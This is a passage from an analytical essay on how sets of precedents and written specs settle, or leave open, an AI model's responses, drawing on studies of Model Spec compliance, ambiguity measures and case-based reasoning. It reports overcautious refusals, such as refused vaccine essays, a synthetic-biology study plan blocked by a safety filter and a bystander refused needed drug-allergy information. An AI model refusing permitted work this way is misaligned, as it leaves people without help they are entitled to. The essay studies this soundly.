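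The researchers treated a standard deviation of 1.5 or more in the models' scores as high disagreement. If six models score 1 and six score 5, the standard deviation is 2, which is above the threshold. If eleven models score 3 and one scores 6, it is only about 0.8, so that single outlier isn't enough to reach the threshold. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

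To see whether disagreement points to problems in the guidance, Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three graders (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole document and judged each response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The researchers flagged a response if most graders did not find it compliant. They did this for 1,000 scenarios of each type:

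| Scenarios | At least one of five responses flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The study defines frequent non-compliance as all five responses failing. This was 4.6 times as common in scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as in random scenarios. The rate rose from 0.7% in the group of scenarios with low disagreement among these models to 9.7% in the group with the highest.

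Zhang and colleagues argue that if models try very different responses and all of them fail, the guidance may be at fault. Some of their examples support this. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but the spec also restricts dangerous information. When a request could serve either research or harm, a model may violate the restriction by answering or fail to assume good intentions by refusing.

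The percentages are weaker evidence for this explanation than they appear, because failures of every kind become more common as disagreement rises. Among scenarios with at least one flagged response, all five were flagged in 4.6% of the random ones and in 6.2% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. That difference could be due to chance, since the random sample contained only about 11 scenarios where all five failed. Looking for disagreement is a good way to find troublesome requests, but one has to read them to learn whether the Model Spec, the training or the difficulty of the request caused the failures.

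The graders also disagreed with one another. Any two of them gave the same verdict on between 67.5% and 76.8% of the 5,000 responses, depending on the pair. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses, while each of the others flagged about 36%. The results therefore depend heavily on the grading rule. In the group with the highest disagreement, all five responses failed in 9.7% of scenarios by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one grader's objection was enough to fail a response.

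Many of these disputes were about what the Model Spec means. A parent who planned to homeschool asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided one. The grader o3 accepted the response because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories was itself factually inaccurate.

The study also contains examples of both ways model disagreement can mislead. The OpenAI models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so they didn't disagree. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless think the refusals violated the Model Spec, which tells models to present perspectives from any part of a spectrum of opinion. They call the tobacco example directly analogous.

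However, the tobacco example does not settle the vaccine request a fortiori. The essay would have to argue for a false medical claim, while a tobacco company's business plan can be entirely accurate. If false medical claims count against helping, the request has an opposing factor that the example lacks. The analogy may still be good, but OpenAI would need another example or a clearer rule to force the same outcome.

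Models can also behave differently for reasons unrelated to their principles. Claude 4 Opus refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology, and Claude 4 Sonnet didn't refuse. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to a separate safety filter that Anthropic had attached to Opus.

The study's percentages don't estimate how often the Model Spec leaves ordinary requests open, because the study used scenarios written to make values conflict. It also tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow the same guidance more closely.

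### When readers disagree

He et al. measured the ambiguity of rules for AI systems by having a panel of language models judge compliance with them in 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the judges give the same verdict and highest when they split evenly. They also tried two remedies from the legal system, and both made the verdicts significantly more consistent. One was to rewrite ambiguous rules, as government agencies do when they turn vague statutes into regulations. The other was to tell the judges which method of interpretation to use.

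Models learn from verdicts, so more consistent verdicts are useful for training. But if a panel agrees after a rule is rewritten, that may be partly because its members share the same habits. A panel with different habits might still find the rule unclear.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what a text leaves undecided, because each rater answers separately, for every case, whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it. Suppose a school's policy bars students from using AI for homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself. The policy doesn't prohibit this, but it doesn't expressly permit it either. Likewise, the lease that didn't mention dogs neither prohibited nor expressly permitted them.

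A rater who says that the policy permits the case and doesn't prohibit it gets a score of 1. One who says the opposite gets 0, and one who answers no to both questions gets 0.5. If x is the average score across raters, the ambiguity of the policy for that case is

4x(1 − x).

This measure is 0 if every rater gives a score of 1 or every rater gives 0, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when the average score is 0.5. The average can be 0.5 because half the raters think the policy permits the case and half think it prohibits it, or because all of them think it does neither. Dong and colleagues separate the two by splitting the measure exactly into a part from each rater's own indecision and a part from differences between raters. The measure comes entirely from differences between raters in the first example and entirely from their own indecision in the second.

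The part of the score that comes from raters' own indecision is the closest measure here of the share of cases left undecided, because it can detect a gap that all readers notice. But the scores are meaningful only for comparing policies on the same cases with the same raters. In the automated version, language models act as raters and deliberately write difficult cases, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that the policy leaves 30% of real cases open. The automated scores correlated substantially with human raters' scores in the one policy area where the researchers compared them.

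Dong and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Clifford and colleagues, who reconstructed written principles from people's preferences between responses. Different models applying the same set of principles agreed only 73% of the time. Clifford and colleagues concluded that one can evaluate principles only together with whoever interprets them. With a set of examples, people still have to interpret each request to decide which factors are present, but after that the test for forced outcomes is mechanical.

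### A procedure for measuring example sets

The formal models suggest a direct way to measure how much of a model's behavior a set of examples settles. The following procedure is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Draw a random sample of real requests. Draw a second sample from requests where mistakes would be especially harmful.
2. Choose a question with two possible answers, such as whether to help or decline.
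3. Have a team write a list of factors and say which answer each one favors, before anyone has tested any requests.
4. Have two people independently describe every example and every sampled request in terms of those factors, and record how often they differ.
5. Test whether the examples force one answer, both answers or neither for each request.
6. If the examples are consistent, report the settled share with a margin of error. Otherwise, report the three proportions from step 5.
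7. Have a second team write its own list of factors, and repeat steps 4 to 6.
8. Give the sampled requests to several models trained on the examples, and compare their responses with the forced answers.

Suppose a developer does this for the assistant and gets the earlier estimate of 81%, give or take 2.4 points. A second team then adds the factor that the person is a child, which favors declining. If the person is a child in 10% of requests, independently of everything else, Precedent A settles a tenth fewer requests and Precedent B settles as many as before, so the expected share of requests settled falls to 73.7%.

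That drop of about 7 points is three times the margin of error. Sampling more requests would shrink the margin but wouldn't show which list is better, so the developer should report both figures and the lists.

A developer could also make the settled share look larger by using a short list of factors. Deleting a factor can only remove conditions that a new request must meet, so it never makes a settled request undecided. But it can make examples contradict each other if that factor was what distinguished them. Checking for consistency therefore catches some lists that are too short, and a second team may notice factors that the first one missed.

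People can also make errors when they describe a request. Whether Precedent A settles a request depends on whether the person is a public figure, whether the answer reveals where the person lives, and whether the asker is hostile. If people misjudge each of these in 5% of requests, and the errors are independent, they will get at least one wrong in about 14% of requests. Not every error changes the result, but if the two people often disagree about hostility, the examples settle less in practice than calculated.

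In the last step, the developer fills in the earlier table of settled and undecided requests with real data. If models differ on a settled request, at least one of them has departed from the examples, or someone has described the request wrongly. If they agree, the developer still has to check that they give the forced answer, since they may all be wrong in the same way. The developer should also check whether the forced answer is sensible. If several models independently reject it for the same reason, the list of factors may be incomplete.

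Undecided requests on which the models differ are obvious candidates for new examples. Undecided requests on which the models agree are easier to overlook, but the examples don't settle those responses either, so a later model trained on the same examples may respond differently.

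## What happens where the examples do not decide

A language model has to respond even when its examples leave a request undecided. The examples still influence its response alongside its own judgment, sometimes in the opposite direction from the one their outcomes suggest.

### Past cases that influence without deciding

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies requests for refunds, warranty repairs and insurance payments. The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's and Apple's, and wrote 310 requests. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times from the policy alone. The researchers kept the 65 close calls, which the model had approved between 25% and 75% of the time.

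In one of them, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in an Airbnb apartment runs out after ten minutes of showering. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. The researchers then added three past cases that were nearly identical to the request. In one set, the facts called for denial. For example, the guests had used up the hot water themselves by leaving a tap running for an hour. In the other set, the facts called for approval, for example because there was no hot water at all. Each set appeared with "approve" as the recorded decision, with "deny", and with no decision. The table gives the percentage of the 65 requests that DeepSeek approved:

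| Facts of the past cases | Recorded as "approve" | No recorded decision | Recorded as "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called for approval | 40.0 | 34.6 | 6.4 |
| Called for denial | 76.7 | 58.5 | 32.1 |

Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 39.1 percentage points, averaged over the two rows. In a separate run, a warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 21.8 points, and an instruction not to rely on them reduced it to 29.1. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also followed the recorded decisions. The study detected no positive effect in the largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, or in the mid-sized GPT-6.1 Terra.

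In the middle column, where the past cases had no recorded decision, DeepSeek surprisingly approved fewer requests alongside cases that deserved approval than alongside cases that deserved denial. All six Claude and GPT models did the same, with gaps of 13 to 41 points depending on the model and the set of past cases. This is a contrast effect. DeepSeek's explanation was that having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to an apartment with no running water.

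Yao and colleagues offer two explanations, and the results fit both. A model may use the stronger cases as evidence of what a request needs and identify what this one lacks, or the stronger cases may simply raise its standard for approval. Either way, the effect can make good judgments worse. GPT-6.1 Sol's judgments matched those of three human annotators 94.9% of the time when it was given no past cases, and less often whenever it was given cases without decisions.

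The formal models suggest that following recorded decisions is partly reasonable. In the hot-water example, the cases that deserve denial are roughly weaker than the guest's request, and those that deserve approval are stronger. Denying a weaker request doesn't require denying a stronger one, so if the recorded decisions are correct, the guest's request stays undecided. Wrong decisions would settle it. For example, if a guest who used up the hot water herself got a refund, this guest must get one too, because his or her request is stronger.

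If the other close calls are built in the same way, a fortiori reasoning explains why approvals rose to 76.7% when weak cases were marked "approve" and fell to 6.4% when strong cases were marked "deny". It doesn't explain why approvals fell from 58.5% to 32.1% when weak cases were marked "deny", the correct decision, and that drop looks like imitation.

In this study, a close call is a request on which one model wavered when it saw only a written policy. Whether a situation is undecided depends instead on a particular set of precedents, so a request can be one without being the other. One suitable precedent could settle the hot-water request without making the policy any clearer. The assistant's two precedents also leave some requests undecided even though every factor points the same way, and few models would waver on those.

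Wavering also varies between models and between runs. When DeepSeek decided each of the 65 requests another 34 times, it stayed between 25% and 75% on only 24 of them. But many of the requests do fall into gaps in the rules. The annotators found that the policy didn't directly decide 35 of the 40 they examined.

### Recognizing differences and judging their importance

When no precedent forces an outcome, someone has to judge how much the differences from past cases matter. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested six models from mid-2025 on this judgment. Each problem paired a new trade-secret dispute with a precedent, both described by four of CATO's factors. The three tasks had 253 problems each, and a program calculated the correct answers.

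In the simplest task, all six models correctly listed the distinctions between the precedent and the new case in every problem. A distinction is either a factor for the precedent's winner that the new case lacks or a factor for the precedent's loser that only the new case has. Under the result model, a precedent forces its outcome exactly when there are no distinctions, so the task amounts to testing whether the outcome is forced.

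A harder task was to judge whether a lawyer could emphasize or downplay a distinction between a precedent and a new case. Suppose the defendant won the precedent after the plaintiff had revealed its secret in a public forum. The plaintiff in the new case didn't do that, but revealed its secret to the defendant in negotiations. The new defendant can downplay the distinction because both disclosures bear on the same broader concern. The five models that reason before they answer got 65% to 92% of these problems right, with GPT-5 scoring highest. The sixth, which answers directly, got 30%.

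In the hardest task, the models had to find every distinction that a lawyer could emphasize and the other side couldn't downplay. The five reasoning models got between 11% and 34% right, and the sixth model got none. A single missed or extra distinction made the whole answer wrong, and today's models are much stronger than these six. But the results still show that the difficulty lies in judging how much a difference matters.

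All of these problems supplied the factors, but a real request arrives as ordinary text. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) tested whether three small open models represent CATO's factors internally. Their tests included 6,992 short passages written to express particular factors, such as one about a company that kept its specifications on a shared drive without access controls. For all 26 factors, a simple classifier using a model's internal activations identified almost perfectly whether a passage expressed the factor.

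However, a classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words did nearly as well, so the activations may largely reflect typical wording. That would be enough to describe clear cases automatically, but it provides little evidence about contested factors, such as whether an asker is hostile.

### Referring the case to a person

A system can pass an undecided case to a person. The Dutch police receive thousands of complaints about online trade fraud every year, many of them about web shops that don't deliver. Odekerken and Bex's *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop* (2020) presents a system to help analysts sort dishonest shops from honest ones with delivery problems.

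The program downloads a shop's pages and applies rules to find factors. For example, if a page shows a trustmark logo but the trustmark company has no record of the shop, the program lists a fake logo as a factor. It then compares the factors with past cases. If a precedent forces an outcome, the program recommends that outcome and shows the precedent. Otherwise it labels the shop "undecided", and an analyst chooses an outcome and adds the decision to the case base. In the result model, adding this decision can't create a contradiction, because no precedent forced the opposite outcome. In models where stated reasons count, the analyst must also avoid reasons that contradict an earlier ranking.

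Analysts check the forced outcomes as well, because the police may have a shop taken offline. Odekerken and Bex worry that people who mostly approve a program's advice will stop noticing its mistakes, so their program shows analysts what could change its advice. In one example, a shop looks honest because its company registration and tax number are valid, but the analyst learns that a payment to a foreign bank account would reverse the conclusion. Analysts can also add factors that the program lacks. They will probably need to, because the makers of counterfeit shops had already adapted to an earlier detection system.

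Referral brings fresh judgment to the cases that the precedents leave open, but it can require many reviewers. If the assistant answered a million requests a day and its precedents left 19% of them undecided, as in the earlier calculation, it would refer 190,000 requests a day. Waiting can also amount to a refusal, as it would for the bystander who needs to know an unconscious man's drug allergies. A police analyst investigating a web shop can usually wait another day. Referral works best where mistakes are serious and delay does little harm.

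### Defaults and similar cases

A simpler method is to give every undecided case the same outcome. Declining by default follows the cautious rule described earlier, and helping by default follows the generous one, so neither default can contradict the assistant's precedents. A default is also easy to explain and predict. But it ignores the differences between undecided cases, so someone has to choose which kind of mistake the assistant will make more often.

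In *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, Nouwens, Borg and Prakken measured how much that choice matters. The Dutch Central Office of Driving Certification decides whether applicants are healthy enough to drive. Clear rules settle many applications, and medical experts decide the rest. The researchers used 30,584 of the experts' decisions, with four fifths as the case base and one fifth for testing.

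The precedents forced exactly one outcome in 2,926 of the 7,630 scored test cases (38%). The other 62% were not all undecided in the formal sense. They included 2,657 cases with free-text notes, which the program couldn't rank, and some of the remaining 2,047 may have had both outcomes forced.

For these 4,704 cases, Nouwens and colleagues tried a default of "fit", a default of "unfit", and copying the outcome of the most similar past case. They also tried using similarity for all the cases and ignoring forced outcomes. In the table, an error is a disagreement with the expert's decision:

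| Method | Accuracy | Fit applicants rejected (of 3,730) | Unfit applicants passed (of 3,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced outcome, otherwise "fit" | 69.6% | 132 | 2,186 |
| Forced outcome, otherwise "unfit" | 63.9% | 2,702 | 52 |
| Forced outcome, otherwise most similar case | 91.2% | 309 | 360 |
| Most similar case throughout | 91.8% | 239 | 387 |

Defaulting to "unfit" passed very few unfit drivers but rejected almost three quarters of the fit ones. Defaulting to "fit" passed more than half of the unfit drivers.

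Similarity did far better. The program compared two applicants on every medical feature and added up the differences. A feature recorded for only one of them counted as a difference of 1. For two different numbers, it divided the gap between them by their sum, so eyesight scores of 0.5 and 1.0 differed by about 0.33. It ignored which outcome each difference favored.

In the paper's results, the combined method did slightly worse than similarity alone, although the abstract ranks it first. Nouwens's master's thesis, *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning* (2024), also concludes that the combination doesn't yet outperform the traditional method. The combined method lost accuracy on the cases with forced outcomes, where those outcomes matched the experts' decisions 93.7% of the time and similarity matched them about 95.2% of the time. The main reason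 is that only 54.5% of the past cases without free text were consistent, so the program sometimes imposed one expert's decision on applicants whom another expert would have judged differently.

A similarity method can agree closely with experts and still treat people inconsistently. Suppose a decision-maker has labeled a 30-year-old with 5 prior offenses high-risk and a 40-year-old with 12 low-risk. These precedents leave open the cases of two 33-year-olds, one with 6 prior offenses and one with 12. By the program's measure, the one with 6 is closer to the high-risk precedent and the one with 12 is closer to the low-risk precedent, so the person with twice as many offenses would get the more lenient label. A default can't produce this reversal, because it gives both people the same label.

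The reversal also disappears if the system records its decisions as it goes. Once it has labeled the 33-year-old with 6 offenses high-risk, that precedent forces the same label for the one with 12. Nouwens and colleagues don't recommend fully automatic decisions, but they think the combined tool might help human experts. The office's staff particularly liked that it could alert them to inconsistencies.

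### When a model's own choices become precedents

A designer could also let the model weigh each undecided request without a fixed rule and record the outcome as a precedent. This uses all the information available to the model, including facts that nobody has listed as factors. It also gives the next person with the same request the same answer, and the case base grows without human work. But the model's first mistakes also become binding.

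Suppose an angry voter asks the assistant about a senator's unpublished travel expenses. The senator is a public figure (p1), the voter is hostile (d3), and no other factor applies. The two precedents leave this request undecided. Assume the right outcome is "help" and the model reaches it nine times in ten.

If the model decides each such request afresh, it will wrongly refuse about 100 of the next 1,000. If it records its first decision and follows it, there is a 90% chance that it will answer all 1,000 correctly and a 10% chance that it will refuse them all. The expected number of mistakes is still 100, so recording doesn't make the model less accurate at first. But suppose the developer replaces it with a model that errs on only 1% of these requests. The expected number of mistakes in the next 1,000 would fall to 10 if no decision had been recorded, but would stay at 100 if one had, because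 the new model has to follow the old one's precedent.

The mistake also affects other requests. If the assistant refuses the voter because of the hostility, it must now refuse every hostile asker who wants unpublished information and has no journalistic purpose. Under the frequencies assumed earlier, this newly settles 7.3% of all requests. Van Woerkom and colleagues proved that adding precedents never undoes a forced outcome, so correcting the mistake requires removing the precedent.

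Removing a precedent may not be enough if the system has also recorded the decisions that followed from it. If one refusal has led to 500 more of the same kind, deleting the original leaves 500 precedents that each force "decline". A system can avoid this by adding a decision as a precedent only when existing precedents left the request undecided, and by noting which precedent forced each of the other decisions. It can also keep the model's own decisions as provisional entries that don't bind until a person confirms them, though two people with the same request may get different answers in the meantime.

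Wrong decisions can spread even if no program enforces them. Yao and colleagues built a store of 780 past cases and used a keyword search to pick three for each request. When they reversed every recorded decision in the store, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points toward the wrong decisions. When they also excluded each request's own near-copies from the search, the shift was still 15.6 points.

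Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no detectable shift of this kind. But for those two models, adding past cases with *correct* decisions reduced agreement with the human annotators by 19.7 and 15.4 points, compared with providing no past cases. The contrast effect may be responsible. A designer could avoid both problems by having a separate program check for forced outcomes and showing the model past cases only when at least one of them forces the outcome. The model would then also lose any useful analogies, so both arrangements are worth testing.

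### Choosing the next case to decide

People can review only some of the undecided cases, so the order matters. The completion procedure described earlier accepts any undecided case that the solver finds. A developer should instead start with cases that come up often, cases where a mistake would do serious harm, and cases whose decision will settle many others.

How much a decision settles depends on the outcome and the stated reason, neither of which the developer knows in advance. But she can calculate a guaranteed minimum for each outcome by assuming that the reviewer will give the narrowest reason, citing every factor on the winning side. Any shorter reason would settle at least as much. She can then rank the undecided requests by the smaller of the two minimums. The table does this for three requests, using the same frequencies as before:

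| Undecided request | Newly settled by "help" | Newly settled by "decline" |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile asker, a public figure, no other factor | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| The published address of a senator and her children | 0.8% | 0.09% |
| A hostile journalist wants the unpublished home address of a celebrity and her children | 1.7% | 0.01% |

The angry voter's question is clearly the best request to decide. Requests with its exact combination of factors make up 5.9% of all requests and almost a third of the undecided ones. Deciding it raises the share of settled requests from 81% to 88.3%, whichever way the decision goes. If every situation counted equally, it would look no better than the request about the senator's family address, because under the narrowest reasons deciding either one newly settles four situations, whatever the outcome.

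The hostile journalist's request shows the risk of looking only at the larger number. A decision to help would settle a fair amount, because an assistant that helps here must also help in many stronger cases. But a reviewer will almost certainly decline, and if she cites all three factors for declining, her decision will settle almost nothing. A developer who has a good idea of how likely each outcome is can rank requests by expected gain instead of by the smaller number, which would also place this request near the bottom.

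She can account for harm by giving dangerous requests extra weight in the same calculation. If she gives ten times the weight to requests that involve a hostile asker or someone's home, the voter's question still comes first, because every request it settles involves a hostile asker.

Sending reviewers the requests on which models waver or disagree is a weaker method, because disagreement between models doesn't reliably show which requests the precedents leave undecided. Disagreement between reviewers is more informative. If two careful people reach different outcomes on the same factors, they may be relying on a fact that the list of factors omits, and the developer should look for it before making either decision binding.

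### How much to leave open

With enough reviewers, a developer could decide every undecided situation in advance. Users could then predict how the assistant would respond, and nobody could gain by searching for gaps. The developer's considered decisions would also replace the model's unexamined habits.

The common law offers a reason to leave open cases undecided until they arise. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts as building a shared ranking of reasons through a procedure that is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". Each court ranks only the reasons in the dispute before it, with the actual facts in view, and leaves the rest to later courts. No one has to foresee every combination of facts, and the law draws on the judgment of many people. Aristotle made a related argument about legislation. He held that human affairs vary so much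 that a general law will sometimes go wrong, and that a judge should then decide as the lawmaker would have if he had known the facts.

The bystander's request illustrates the danger of deciding too early. A reviewer working through hypothetical combinations of factors sees "medical" and "cannot give consent" and reasonably declines. The list doesn't include the fact that someone needs the information to treat the patient, which a reviewer facing the real request would see at once.

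Horty's argument applies only partly to language models. Judges differ in experience and values, so decisions by many judges can correct for one judge's blind spots, but copies of the same model all share the same ones. Courts also publish their decisions one at a time, and the losing party can often appeal. A model may answer thousands of undecided requests before anyone reviews one. If nobody records and reviews its answers, no shared ranking develops, and the model's habits determine the outcomes in situations that the examples leave open.

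Closing the gap also removes less freedom than it seems to, because a new factor for the losing side can reopen settled cases. If the assistant can recognize that the bystander needs the information for treatment and add this as a factor for helping, the earlier refusals don't stop it from answering.

The strongest reason for leaving some outcomes open is that a request may involve facts that aren't on the list of factors. A developer can provide for this directly by letting people add factors, as the police system does for its analysts. For combinations of known factors, there is a good case for having people decide the common and dangerous ones early. The rare ones can wait until somebody asks, because the reviewer will then have the whole request in front of her. But an assistant that sorts every request by a fixed list of factors can't notice what the list leaves out, so it would refuse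 the bystander even if its case base were complete and consistent.
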